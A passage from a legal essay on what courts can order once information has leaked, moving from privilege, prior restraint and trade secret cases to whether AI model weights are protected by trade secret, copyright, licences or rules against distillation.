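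The reasoning closely resembles the first row of the table. Because the harm would be permanent and the delay short, the FBI and Patriarca had to show a lower chance of success than usual, but they still had to show some.

The government won a similar stay in the Supreme Court in *John Doe Agency v. John Doe Corp.* (1989), which let it withhold audit documents while it asked the Court to hear the case. But judges do not always grant a stay. A Justice Department newsletter describes a 1991 dispute in which a California judge ordered the Commerce Department to release unpublished statistics immediately, leaving no time even for an expedited appeal. After a hearing, a divided Ninth Circuit refused to suspend the release, so the government had to ask the Supreme Court to do so.

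### Privilege and the long wait to appeal

A party ordered to disclose privileged documents in the middle of a federal lawsuit can normally appeal only after the final judgment. By then its opponent has had the documents for months or years.

Norman Carpenter, a shift supervisor at Mohawk Industries, told the personnel department that the company was employing undocumented immigrants. Mohawk was already fighting a class action that accused it of hiring such workers to hold down wages. It sent Carpenter to its lawyer in that case. Carpenter alleged that the lawyer pressed him to take back what he had said, and that Mohawk fired him when he refused. He sued and asked for information about the meeting. The trial judge agreed with Mohawk that the information was privileged, but ruled that the company had waived the privilege by giving its own account of these events in the class action.

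In *Mohawk Industries, Inc. v. Carpenter* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to let Mohawk immediately appeal an order to disclose material it claimed was protected by attorney-client privilege. Mohawk argued that disclosure would irreparably destroy the material's confidentiality. The Court answered that if the trial judge was wrong, an appeals court could later cancel the judgment and order a new trial without the privileged material or anything derived from it. Mohawk also argued that privilege is a right not to disclose in the first place. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the Court, accepted that an order to disclose intrudes on confidentiality, but doubted that the timing of appeals affects how openly clients talk to their lawyers. She reasoned that few clients seeking advice think about a mistaken disclosure order, let alone when they could appeal it.

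Her decision would also apply to every other privilege ruling. Appeals courts uphold most of these rulings, and an automatic right to appeal each one immediately would delay trials and add to the appeals courts' work. Some litigants would suffer harm that a later appeal could repair only imperfectly, but she did not think this justified giving everyone who loses a privilege ruling an immediate appeal.

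*Mohawk* is consistent with *Providence Journal*. The newspaper's lawsuit sought only access to the documents, so after disclosure an appeals court would have had nothing left to give the FBI. An appeals court could still give Mohawk a new trial without the privileged material, which is much the same remedy that Judge King gave the owners of the Cutter memorandum. A new trial helps a company that mainly fears what a jury will hear, but it does much less for one that fears what its competitors, its customers or the plaintiffs in its other lawsuits will learn. Justice Clarence Thomas, who agreed with the result, pointed out that Mohawk might be such a company because the ruling had already affected the class action. For this kind of problem, Sotomayor pointed to protective orders, which trial judges can issue to limit how far the information spreads.

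The Court left three ways to get earlier review. The trial judge can permit an immediate appeal. The party can disobey the order and appeal the penalty. It can also ask the appeals court for a writ of mandamus, an extraordinary order that directs a lower court to correct a serious error.

KBR, a defence contractor, used the third route. Harry Barko, a former employee, accused it of inflating costs and taking kickbacks on military contracts in wartime Iraq, and asked for the records of its internal investigation. The trial judge held that the records were not privileged because regulations required KBR to investigate, whether or not it wanted legal advice. He refused permission to appeal and ordered KBR to produce the records within days.

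Kavanaugh (2014), then a judge on the D.C. Circuit, granted the writ in *In re Kellogg Brown & Root*. The company (KBR) had to show that it had no other adequate remedy, that it was clearly and indisputably right, and that the writ was appropriate in the circumstances. Kavanaugh thought that privilege holders could often meet the first condition, since an appeal after judgment comes when "the cat is out of the bag". He said they rarely meet the second, because an ordinary mistake by the trial judge is not enough. KBR met the second condition because *Upjohn* had protected an almost identical investigation. Legal advice only had to be one of the significant purposes of KBR's investigation, but the trial judge had in effect required it to be the only one.

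The trial judge then ordered disclosure again, ruling that KBR had waived its privilege. The D.C. Circuit held in *In re Kellogg Brown & Root* (2015) that this ruling was also clearly wrong. KBR was unusual in getting two such errors corrected in time. Amazon failed to meet the same high bar when it asked the Ninth Circuit to overturn the ruling in *De Coster*. Mandamus offers little protection to a privilege holder facing a ruling that is wrong but not clearly wrong, even though the disclosure will be just as permanent.

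### When the publisher already has the information

The FBI had to make a serious legal argument to hold back its files, and KBR had to show an obvious error. To stop a newspaper from printing information the newspaper already has, a government must prove much more, because the First Amendment makes prior restraints very hard to justify.

In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the government tried to stop the *Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of American policy in Vietnam. The Supreme Court ruled against the government by six votes to three, although the justices knew that publication could not be undone. Macmillan's *The Evolution of Censorship* quotes Justice Hugo Black, who wrote that the press must be free to publish news "without censorship, injunctions, or prior restraints". Two others in the majority would have allowed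 an injunction if publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage to the country, but they did not think the government had proved this.

Eight years later, a judge thought the government had met the test. *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Its editor sent a draft to the Department of Energy to have the technical parts checked, and the government sued. In March 1979, the judge in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979) issued a temporary order against publication, then replaced it with a preliminary injunction. Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"* reports his view that a mistaken ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe First Amendment rights, but a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

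This is Posner's comparison in words, seven years before he wrote the formula, and it shows how the reasoning can go wrong. The end of civilisation, however unlikely, outweighs almost any loss on the other side, so a government that could describe a terrible enough outcome would always win. Requiring the harm to be direct and immediate limits this, because the government then has to show how this particular publication would cause the harm, and soon. Whether Morland's article met that requirement was open to doubt, since the magazine maintained that the article's contents were already public.

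The injunction bound the magazine, its staff and its agents, but not anyone else who knew or could work out the same physics. After the March hearing, other articles appeared, and the magazine asked the judge to reconsider. The Western District of Wisconsin's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records its argument that "the secret is out". Morland's article described three key ideas: separate stages, compression and radiation coupling. If all three were in the public domain, stopping one magazine could not keep them from foreign governments. More articles followed, including in other newspapers, and the government dropped the case. The magazine printed the article in November 1979, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*.

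The Supreme Court never reviewed the injunction, so it is weak authority for stopping a publication, even one about nuclear weapons. How the case ended is more instructive. The permanence of disclosure had been the government's best argument in March, but it became the magazine's once others had published the same ideas. An injunction could no longer keep those ideas secret, yet it still prevented the magazine from speaking. In the formula, Hp had fallen to whatever one more article would add, while Hd had not shrunk.

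The order delayed the article by about eight months. That would have been a benefit if a foreign weapons programme had needed the article and had no other source, but nobody has shown that one did. The magazine had to go back to court and argue that there was no longer a secret to protect. An injunction with an expiry date, as Bray recommends, would instead have required the government to prove after a few months that there still was a secret.

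## What a court can order after disclosure

The government dropped its case against *The Progressive* after publication elsewhere had made an order against one magazine pointless. After most leaks, suing is still worthwhile because a court can order a particular person to pay, hand over a copy or stop using the information, even though it cannot make people forget what they have read. How much the court can demand depends mainly on how that person got the information.

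Under Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an injunction binds the parties, their employees and agents, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them, but not an unrelated person who has a copy and acts alone.

### Damages from the person who took it

Someone who steals a trade secret, or an employee who breaks a promise to keep one, can still owe damages after the secret becomes public. The award is generally the owner's loss or the wrongdoer's gain, whichever is greater, under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition* (1995), a nonbinding summary of court-made law that judges often follow. If the disclosure destroyed the secret, the loss may be the secret's market value at the time of the wrong. If the secret was the owner's central asset, the court can sometimes use the fall in the value of the whole business. The award may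 be smaller if the secret would probably have come out anyway, and the owner can collect only as much as the defendant can pay.

It is less obvious whether the thief may use the information once it is public. Harold Quase designed a system for storing materials underwater. He believed that the United States Rubber Company had obtained it through someone he had told in confidence, then used it in work for the Navy. A Navy publication described that work in December 1960. Quase's successor company sued in March 1964, and the trial judge ruled that it had missed the three-year deadline because the wrong was complete when the rubber company acquired the secret.

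Tamm (1966), in *Underwater Storage, Inc. v. United States Rubber Company*, reversed that ruling for the D.C. Circuit in what he called an extremely close case. Assuming the allegations were true, he held that each use of a stolen secret is a new wrong, so the owner could recover for any use in the three years before it sued. Publication might allow everyone else to copy the secret, but it did not excuse the person who took it or anyone who received it from that person knowing of the theft.

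The rubber company had objected that on this view someone could sue it a hundred years later for using information that had long been public. The law has since moved partly towards the company's position. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act treats continuing misappropriation as a single claim with one deadline for suing, and the American Law Institute would award money for use after publication only as far as needed to remove an unfair advantage. In *Bunner*, the California Court of Appeal read *Underwater Storage* narrowly, as a decision about damages rather than injunctions.

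### Taking away a head start

A competitor who steals a secret can start using it before honest rivals can, and may already have a factory running by the time the secret becomes public. A head-start injunction bars the wrongdoer from using the information, even after it is public, for as long as the wrong gave an advantage. The Utah Code's *Injunctive relief* (2023), Utah's version of the uniform act, requires a judge to end an injunction when the trade secret no longer exists, but allows "an additional reasonable period of time" to eliminate the commercial advantage.

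Suppose a company steals a manufacturing process it would have needed 36 months to develop and put into use honestly. Twelve months after the theft, the owner's patent reveals the process. An honest rival reading the patent would need eight months to start production, so it would be ready in month 20, while the thief is ready in month 12. An injunction lasting until month 20 removes the thief's advantage, and a longer one would keep the thief out of a market everyone else may enter.

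If the thief published the process, the American Law Institute suggests that an injunction may continue until the thief could readily have obtained the information by proper means, which in this example might be month 36. Otherwise a thief could shorten the order by publishing. But if many other companies have started using the process by then, stopping the thief from using it does little for the owner, and damages may be enough. Some courts have instead refused any injunction once the secret is public.

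*K-2 Ski Company v. Head Ski Co* (Wallace, 1974) shows how a court decides how long an injunction should last, although the secrets in that case had not become public. William Crocker, who had been in charge of making K-2's fibreglass skis, moved to Head, a rival. K-2 claimed twelve trade secrets and proved two. The trial court barred Head from using one for a year and the other for two years, and the Ninth Circuit agreed that the right measure was the time Head would have needed to develop its ski without them.

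Head had already spent 27 months under a preliminary injunction, longer than either period. Wallace sent the case back so that the trial court could decide whether that injunction had already removed the advantage. K-2 said Head had not obeyed the order. A court can also award damages alongside a head-start injunction, since the injunction does not compensate the owner for sales it has already lost.

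### Getting copies back

A court can order a wrongdoer to return documents, blueprints and other physical records of a secret. This is only a partial remedy because the wrongdoer may remember what the records contained, but the Supreme Court treated it as a real remedy in *Church of Scientology of California v. United States* (1992).

The Internal Revenue Service wanted recordings of conversations between Church of Scientology officials and their lawyers, which a California court clerk was holding. The Church claimed privilege and lost. While it was appealing, the clerk gave the agency copies, and the Ninth Circuit dismissed the appeal because it thought there was nothing left to decide. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It accepted that a judge could no longer prevent the invasion of privacy or fully repair it. But a judge could still order the government to return or destroy its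 copies, and that possibility was enough for the appeal to continue. The Court did not decide whether the Church was entitled to such an order.

That seems to conflict with *Providence Journal*, where Campbell thought an appeal would be pointless once the FBI had surrendered its files. Much of the difference comes from who received the documents. The tax authorities had copies in their own files and could be expected to obey a judge. The newspaper wanted the FBI's documents so it could tell its readers what they said, and readers who had learned the contents would have nothing to return.

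People who accept leaked files knowing where they came from are nearly as exposed to court orders as the person who leaked them. Weinstein, a federal judge in Brooklyn, dealt with a group of such recipients in *Zyprexa Litigation* in February 2007. About 30,000 lawsuits accused Eli Lilly of giving inadequate warnings about its antipsychotic drug Zyprexa, which patients blamed for obesity and diabetes. Lilly had produced millions of documents, many of them under a protective order that David Egilman, an expert witness for the patients, had promised in writing to obey. Weinstein found that Egilman had conspired with James Gottstein, a lawyer in Alaska, who subpoenaed the confidential documents in an unrelated case. Gottstein sent them to various people, including a *New York Times* reporter, and the newspaper published excerpts within days.

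Weinstein ordered eight people to return their copies and stop distributing them. They were Egilman, Gottstein and six recipients who had refused to give the documents back. All eight remained free to discuss and write about what they had read. He issued no order against nine others who had returned their copies, because they had shown that they respected the court and were unlikely to harm Lilly.

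The six recipients had not signed the protective order. They relied on a 1930 opinion by Judge Learned Hand, under which a court may punish an outsider only for helping a party disobey an injunction. Weinstein answered that Hand's opinion concerned punishment for breaking an existing order, and that a court could still name new people in a new order if they threatened irreparable harm. He also thought the burden on the recipients was small, because they had no right to the documents and could apply to have them unsealed.

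Newspaper readers already knew the gist of the documents, and Weinstein conceded that copies might be on other websites. His best argument for the order was that the people it bound had the files themselves, and some had shown that they meant to spread them. He also wanted to deter people from breaking court orders. The American Law Institute says that injunctions meant only to punish or deter are ordinarily inappropriate in trade secret cases. But a judge also has to protect the discovery process, since companies will resist handing over documents if protective orders aren't enforced. The decision therefore gives less support to an owner whose secrets leaked outside discovery.

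### Recipients who did not know

Someone who receives a secret with no reason to suspect a wrong is not liable for using it until they learn, or should have realised, that it was someone else's secret. According to the American Law Institute, they are then liable only for use and disclosure after that point. An owner can inform a recipient by letter, so owners have good reason to write to everyone they can identify. "Studious ignorance" may not protect a recipient who should have asked questions.

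It is harder to decide what to order against a recipient who has already relied on the information. A manufacturer might buy a process in good faith, spend $10 million on a factory, and then learn that the seller had stolen the process. Ordering the factory to close would protect the secret's owner but harm a buyer who did nothing wrong. Some courts have held that such a buyer owes nothing, even for continued use. The American Law Institute prefers to keep the buyer liable but adjust the remedy, for instance by letting it use the process for a reasonable royalty. A royalty works in this case because the secret's owner mainly wants money, but it would not help an owner whose main worry was that the recipient might pass the information on.

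People can also receive a secret by accident, as when a supplier emails a design to the wrong customer. A customer who realises the mistake becomes liable for using or disclosing the design, unless the owner's failure to take reasonable precautions caused the mistake. This is close to the rule under which Arena lost its privilege.

### Websites and the companies behind them

Lilly also asked Weinstein to bar five websites from posting the documents. A preliminary injunction had covered the sites since January, and none had disobeyed it. Weinstein nevertheless left them out of the final order. Closing five sites out of millions would hardly lower the risk to Lilly, and he called it "a fruitless exercise of the court's equitable power". He was also reluctant to restrict a major means of free speech for so little benefit.

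A year later, Judge Jeffrey White in San Francisco issued the kind of order that Weinstein had avoided. The Swiss bank Julius Baer said that WikiLeaks had published stolen documents about its clients, along with some forgeries. Nobody appeared for WikiLeaks at the first hearing. The bank reached an agreement with Dynadot, the company that had registered the domain name wikileaks.org, and on February 15, 2008, White approved an order that locked the domain name and stopped it from leading to the site.

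Dynadot controlled only the site's address, and the Federation of American Scientists (2008) reported that WikiLeaks' mirror sites, which held copies of its material in other countries, kept working. On February 29, after hearing from press and civil liberties groups, White dissolved the order. In *Bank Julius Baer & Co. Ltd v. Wikileaks* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2008), he found that the order had had "exactly the opposite effect as was intended". The mirrors had spread the documents around the world, and more people had learned where to find them from press coverage of the order.

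White had other reasons to lift the order. American federal courts generally cannot hear a dispute of this kind between foreigners, and the owner of the domain name turned out to be an Australian living in Kenya. The order also raised serious First Amendment problems, because it blocked an entire website to suppress some of the documents on it. He suggested he might consider a narrower order requiring WikiLeaks to remove details identifying the bank's clients. That would have been easier to justify, since the clients' privacy was the bank's best argument, but it would have done little about the unredacted copies on sites beyond the court's reach.

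An order against the only website carrying a document could still work if the owner receives the order before anyone makes copies. The two cases do not show that such orders always fail, since the sites in *Zyprexa* had obeyed and White was dealing with an organisation built to survive censorship.

American owners face a further obstacle when the site only hosts what its users post. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects hosts from many claims over users' content, with an exception for intellectual property. *Publishing Trade Secrets*, an older guide for online publishers from the Digital Media Law Project, says it is unsettled whether state trade secret claims fall within that exception. Congress created a federal trade secret claim in 2016 but specified that the new law was not an intellectual property law for the purposes of other statutes, so the exception is hard to use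 for that claim. Copyright owners can instead send the host a takedown notice.

### The press

A publisher that had no part in the wrongdoing has the strongest position of anyone who knowingly uses leaked information. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), an unknown person illegally recorded a call between a union's president and its chief negotiator during a dispute over teachers' pay. Someone left the tape in a local campaigner's mailbox. The campaigner gave it to a radio host, who played it on air. The negotiator sued under the federal wiretapping statute, which prohibited people from disclosing a call they had reason to know was illegally recorded. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected the broadcast.

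Weinstein lists three main conditions of the ruling: the publisher played no part in the illegal recording, obtained the tape lawfully, and was speaking about a matter of public concern. Two of the six justices in the majority wrote separately to narrow the ruling further, stressing that the callers had talked of violence and so had less claim to privacy. The Court left open whether a newspaper could be punished for publishing information it had itself acquired unlawfully.

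*Bartnicki* did not settle the position for trade secrets. The Digital Media Law Project's guide notes that the Court set them aside on the assumption that they are matters of purely private concern. But some trade secrets may concern the public, such as a secret memorandum showing that a factory is polluting a river. The guide argues that a publisher who got such a memorandum from a source should have a good defence. In the 2003 DeCSS case, the California Supreme Court thought that the technical information in the program did not involve a matter of public concern.

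Lilly never asked for an order against the reporter who received the Zyprexa documents, or against his newspaper, so Weinstein did not have to decide whether these limits would have prevented one. The decision would have been difficult because the documents concerned the safety of a widely used drug, but Weinstein found that the reporter had helped to arrange the leak by putting Egilman in touch with Gottstein.

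Judges are even more reluctant to stop a publication than to award damages for it. In *CBS v. Davis* (1994), a meatpacking company persuaded a state court to block undercover footage from its plant, partly by claiming that a broadcast would reveal trade secrets. Justice Harry Blackmun suspended the order because possible economic harm did not justify a prior restraint. He was acting alone, so the decision is not strong precedent. A publisher who defeats such an order may still owe damages later, and one who personally promised confidentiality may get no First Amendment protection.

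### Products made from the information

A wrongdoer who returns every document may still have a product built with them. The American Law Institute extends liability to products "substantially derived" from a secret, even if the wrongdoer has improved on it, but not to products to which the secret contributed very little. A court will normally bar only the use of the secret and what derives from it, but it may have to bar a whole product if the secret is an essential part of it. K-2 wanted an order covering Head's entire ski, but it had not proved that its whole manufacturing process was secret.

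The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further with AI models. Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, used its customers' pictures to develop face-recognition software. The FTC accused it of misleading customers about face recognition in the app and of keeping their photographs after they closed their accounts. A 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete the photographs from closed accounts and any models or algorithms it had developed using customers' facial data. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, accepted a similar requirement in a case about children's data.

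Deleting the photographs alone would have achieved little, because a trained model keeps working without them. Deleting the model takes away what the company gained, as a head-start injunction is also meant to do. But a head-start injunction ends when an honest competitor would have caught up, while deletion is permanent, and the company must pay to train a new model on data it may lawfully use.

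Deleting a model means deleting its weights, so these settlements are more directly relevant than any of the trade secret cases. They have two weaknesses as precedents. Everalbum and WW agreed to the terms, so no judge had to decide whether the FTC could impose them on a company that resisted. The Everalbum terms also covered models built even partly from the data, which is reasonable when improperly used photographs are a large part of the training set but would be severe if they made up 0.1% of it. Under trade secret law's test of substantial derivation, a judge has more room to consider how much the wrongdoer gained.

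### What one more publication adds

In the *Spycatcher* case, English courts had to decide whether to restrain newspapers from reporting information that readers could already find elsewhere. Peter Wright, a retired officer of the security service MI5, had written a memoir called *Spycatcher*, and the British government obtained temporary orders against newspapers that reported its contents. In July 1987 the book went on sale in the United States, and British readers could easily import it. In 1988 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused to make the orders permanent because the duty of confidence protects only information that is still confidential, and further reports could do no significant extra damage once the book was on sale worldwide.

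The House of Lords still made the *Sunday Times* give up its profits from an extract it had printed just before the American publication. Several judges also thought Wright himself should not be free to publish in Britain, which resembles Tamm's refusal to let a wrongdoer benefit from publication. In 1991 the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain had violated the newspapers' freedom of expression by keeping the temporary orders in force after the book came out in America.

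In *PJS v News Group Newspapers* (2016), an injunction was kept in place even though the information it covered had been widely published. A married entertainer had obtained an order stopping a tabloid from reporting his sexual encounters with other people. An American magazine then named him, as did a Scottish newspaper, and anyone in England could find his name online. The Court of Appeal lifted the injunction, but the UK Supreme Court restored it by four votes to one. The majority reasoned that privacy law protects people from intrusion as well as from the loss of a secret, and that front-page stories and unrestricted coverage in England would intrude further and more intensely on the entertainer, his spouse and their young children. Lord Toulson dissented because he thought the story was already so widely available that the injunction served little purpose.

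He was right that the order could not restore secrecy, but the majority answered that it could still prevent a separate harm. The DVD association could not make that argument. The California Court of Appeal found no evidence that the disclosure the association wanted to stop would cause "more or different harm" than the general spread of DeCSS. In Posner's formula, the irreparable harm from refusing an injunction had fallen close to zero for the association but remained substantial for the family.

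Whether an order stops a publication, removes a head start or recovers a copy, the question is whether making it against this particular person would still prevent any harm. The answer can differ between defendants on the same day. For example, if a former employee holds the only complete file and a hundred websites carry extracts, an order against the employee would be useful even if orders against the websites would achieve nothing.

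## Which legal protections weights have

A court will order someone to delete a model or stop running it only if the developer has a legal right against that person. Trade secret law fits weights well while the developer keeps them secret, but publication ends that protection. Copyright would survive publication, though it may not cover weights. A contract can also outlast publication, but it binds only the people who agreed to it.

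### Closed weights as trade secrets

Weights on a guarded server plausibly meet the definition of a trade secret. Rivals would pay a great deal for them, ordinary users cannot see them, and leading developers spend money protecting them. Tishler (2026), in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, thinks the weights of leading models "comfortably satisfy" the test. Camilla Hrdy, a law professor at Rutgers, says only that weights are "potentially" trade secrets and notes that AI companies treat them that way, in Written Description's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025). Gatto and Walter, in *Can You Keep (an AI) Secret?*, describe lawsuits over robotic hands, accent-conversion software and other AI technology, but none of those cases decided whether weights qualify.

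Trade secret law also does not require a human creator, so a company can hold a trade secret in information that a computer produced by itself, for as long as the information stays secret. Patent law requires a human inventor, and it normally makes an application public within 18 months.

Selling access to a model does not by itself end trade secret protection for its weights. Courts have continued to protect source code as a trade secret after companies distributed a program widely, because buyers received only a compiled version that is hard to translate back. Users of a hosted model receive even less, since only the answers leave the developer's computers. Arkeyo, by contrast, lost its case because it had put the working program itself online.

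The developer must still show that the defendant did something wrong. xAI accused OpenAI of poaching its employees and encouraging them to steal confidential information. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026, with permission to amend it, because xAI had pointed to eight departing employees but not to any misconduct by OpenAI. Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas* describes a later ruling, in which the court reasoned that a company that passively receives a secret has at most acquired it, and has not used or disclosed it. If a rival obtained a developer's weights, the developer would therefore want evidence that the rival had asked for them or run them.

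### What an open release gives up

A developer that publishes its weights ends the trade secret in them but does not necessarily lose its other secrets. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) object to calling AI simply "open" or "closed", since it consists of many components that different parties control and can open separately. Trade secrecy also applies to each component separately. After an open release, the developer can still keep secret its training data, its methods for filtering that data, its training settings, and any larger or later model. Even a dataset collected from public sources can qualify as a trade secret, like other secret combinations of known elements.

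Releasing weights for others to run means disclosing the model's architecture, which is how its units are arranged and connected, because nobody can run the weights without knowing it. Release may also make other secrets easier to work out. If an unreleased version differs from the published one only by routine fine-tuning, a court might find that competitors could readily reproduce it.

Regulation can also reduce how much stays secret. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to document training and testing for the authorities and to summarise the content they trained on, according to the law firm Steptoe. A developer can give documents to a regulator in confidence and still keep them secret, as Monsanto did with its pesticide data. But anything revealed in a summary that anyone may read is no longer secret.

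### Whether weights have an author

A novelist who has sold a million copies of a book can still sue someone who prints more without permission. Copyright in weights would likewise let a developer sue people who copied them, even people who had never dealt with the developer. But American copyright requires a human author and does not cover procedures, processes or methods of operation, so weights may not qualify.

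Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that copyright probably doesn't protect weights, both because they lack a human author and because they are functional. People choose the data and the training method, but an automated process sets the billions of numbers. The Copyright Office has compared someone who prompts an image generator to someone who commissions a painting, because the machine determines how the instructions are carried out. Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning applies to training. They consider weights functional because the numbers specify how to turn inputs into outputs.

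The best argument for copyright in weights compares them to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes. Copying object code is infringement even though it is numerical, functional, unreadable to most people and generated automatically by software. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code translates a program that people wrote, whereas nobody wrote an earlier version of the weights. A defender could answer that developers still control the result. Researchers have, for instance, trained models to express chosen political viewpoints. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* suggests that high-level control over training might be enough for authorship, although it treats the functional nature of weights as a harder obstacle.

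Henderson and Lemley have the better argument for most large models. A developer may make creative choices about how its model behaves, but those choices do not determine the particular numbers that a downloader copies. The argument for authorship is stronger for a small model trained on examples its developer wrote.

Recent rulings and official statements support the human-author requirement but don't settle whether weights can be copyrighted. In January 2025 the Copyright Office concluded that "the case has not been made" for extra protection of AI-generated material, according to Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Issues Report on Copyrightability of Works Incorporating AI-Generated Material*. Two months later, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused copyright for a picture whose owner, Stephen Thaler, had named his AI system as its author. The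 Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 2, 2026, as Ham notes. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the appeals court thought Thaler had waived the argument that directing the system made him the author. The court therefore didn't rule on that argument, and a developer claiming copyright in weights would make much the same one.

Other people may also have copyright claims over the weights. The law firm Perkins Coie reports that the Copyright Office took the position in a May 2025 document that weights may contain copies of works used in training, so distributing a model could infringe the rights of authors and publishers. The Office had not formally published the final version by September 2026, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*. A developer could try to exploit this theory by making its model memorise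 text the developer owned, then claiming copyright in the stored copy. Henderson and Lemley doubt that any developer would try, because AI companies are telling courts in other cases that their models do not store such copies.

The European Union's database right might also protect weights. It covers databases whose makers invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents. It lasts 15 years and can begin again after a substantial new investment. If it covered weights, only developers based in the European Union could use it to control copying and some altered versions after release. The main difficulty is that the European Court of Justice does not count money spent creating the contents towards the required investment. Wolters Kluwer's article argues that training organises information already present in the data. That seems strained, because the weights' particular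 values do not exist until training produces them.

### Whom a licence binds

Many open-weight models come with a licence that forbids certain uses. Software licences normally depend on copyright. Copying the program without permission would be illegal, so the owner can set conditions for permission and anyone who breaks them loses it. If weights have no copyright, nobody needs permission to copy them, and the developer has to rely on contract to enforce the licence.

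Suppose Ana downloads a model from its developer's official page, where she has to accept the terms. She posts a copy elsewhere without the terms, and Ben downloads it.

| Possible claim by the developer | Against Ana | Against Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | None, because the developer published the weights | None |
| Copyright | Only if the weights have it | Only if the weights have it |
| European database right | Only if the weights qualify and the developer is based in the EU | The same |
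| Contract | Yes, if the terms are enforceable | Probably none, because he agreed to nothing |

The developer might sue Ana for posting the copy without the terms, but winning would not bind Ben. Many open licences expressly allow people to share the model. Henderson and Lemley report that users regularly re-upload models with the licence changed or missing.

Even a claim against Ana could fail. Contract is a matter of state law, and federal copyright law overrides state claims that protect the same rights as copyright. Courts disagree about when this happens. The Seventh Circuit held in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) that copyright law does not override an ordinary contract, because the contract binds only the two parties to it. In 2022 the Second Circuit rejected a claim by Genius, a website that transcribes song lyrics. Genius had tried to use its terms of service to stop Google from copying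 lyrics that Genius did not own. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on training competing models to fare badly under the Second Circuit's approach. They think bans on harmful uses have a better chance, because a rule against impersonating someone, for example, protects more than control over copying.

Developers have done little to test these terms. Meta sent takedown notices over unofficial copies of LLaMA, then gave up. As of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its rules on responsible use, although people were openly using image models to make sexual images of others without their consent. San Francisco's city attorney sued the owners of websites that offered to make such images, but he relied on a state statute, so his case did not depend on anyone having accepted a licence.

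### Learning from a model's answers

A developer that keeps its weights secret still has to let customers see the model's outputs. In distillation, someone uses those outputs to train another model. They send the first model, called the teacher, many questions and record its answers, then adjust the weights of a second model, the student, until it gives similar answers. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones.

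AI developers object when competitors distill their models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through fraudulent accounts. Anthropic called this a violation of its terms of service, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that his American company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

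Ordinary distillation does not disclose the teacher's weights. The student has different weights, often far fewer, and its owner still cannot run the teacher. But the teacher's developer has lost some of the commercial advantage that secrecy was supposed to protect. Other techniques come closer to disclosure. Henderson and Lemley cite 2024 research that recovered the exact values of some of a closed model's layers from its outputs.

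Trade secret law allows reverse engineering, which means obtaining a product fairly and working out how it functions. A customer who pays for a model and studies its answers seems to be doing that. According to The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights*, the European Court of Justice similarly held in 2012 that a lawful user may observe, study and test a program to understand the ideas behind it. *You wouldn’t steal a car or clone Claude* doubts that answers available to thousands of users can be secret, although it notes that a contract may restrict reverse engineering.

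The developer's best precedent is *Compulife v. Newman* (2020). A bot had collected more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. The Eleventh Circuit said that gathering more than any human practicably could might be improper, even though anyone could look up a single quote. Tishler thinks a court could easily apply this to distillation. However, the quotes came from the secret database, so collecting enough of them reproduced part of it, whereas a model's answers are not pieces of its weights. Variant's *License to Distill* notes that no court has treated outputs as a proxy for the secrets behind them. Variant, an investor, favours distillation as a check on the leading laboratories, but Tishler also knows of no published decision on the question.

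A developer has a stronger case if the distiller lied to get access, since the law counts misrepresentation as an improper means. What the terms of service add is less clear. Hrdy (2025), in *OpenEvidence v. Pathway*, doubts that courts will read mass-market terms as creating a duty of confidence. She was writing about a case in which OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, accused a competitor of tricking its chatbot into revealing hidden instructions. The case could have produced a ruling on whether clever questioning is an improper means, but OpenEvidence dropped its trade secret claims and continued with breach of contract.

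Even a good legal claim is hard to enforce. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* notes that a company must prove who was behind the accounts used for distillation and what harm they caused. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have responded by sharing information to detect distillation, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). If a distiller publishes its student model, thousands of businesses may build on it without knowing where it came from. Tishler asks when such a business would have "reason to know" of the original wrong, and the cases offer no clear answer.

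### Where weights stop resembling documents

Judge King could keep the Cutter memorandum from the jury because courts can exclude evidence from a trial. Declaring a model confidential doesn't remove its capabilities, so a model that can help someone write malicious software works just as well after the ruling.

Trade secret law reaches conduct outside the courtroom, but it protects the owner's competitive advantage, and the safety harms people fear from weights would fall mainly on others. If criminals used a stolen model to defraud pensioners, the developer could sue over its lost business, but the pensioners would have no trade secret claim. The developer could also end this protection at any time by publishing the weights, whatever the risk to others. A judge deciding whether to grant an injunction may consider harm to outsiders, as Posner's formula allows, but only after someone with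 a legal right has asked for one.

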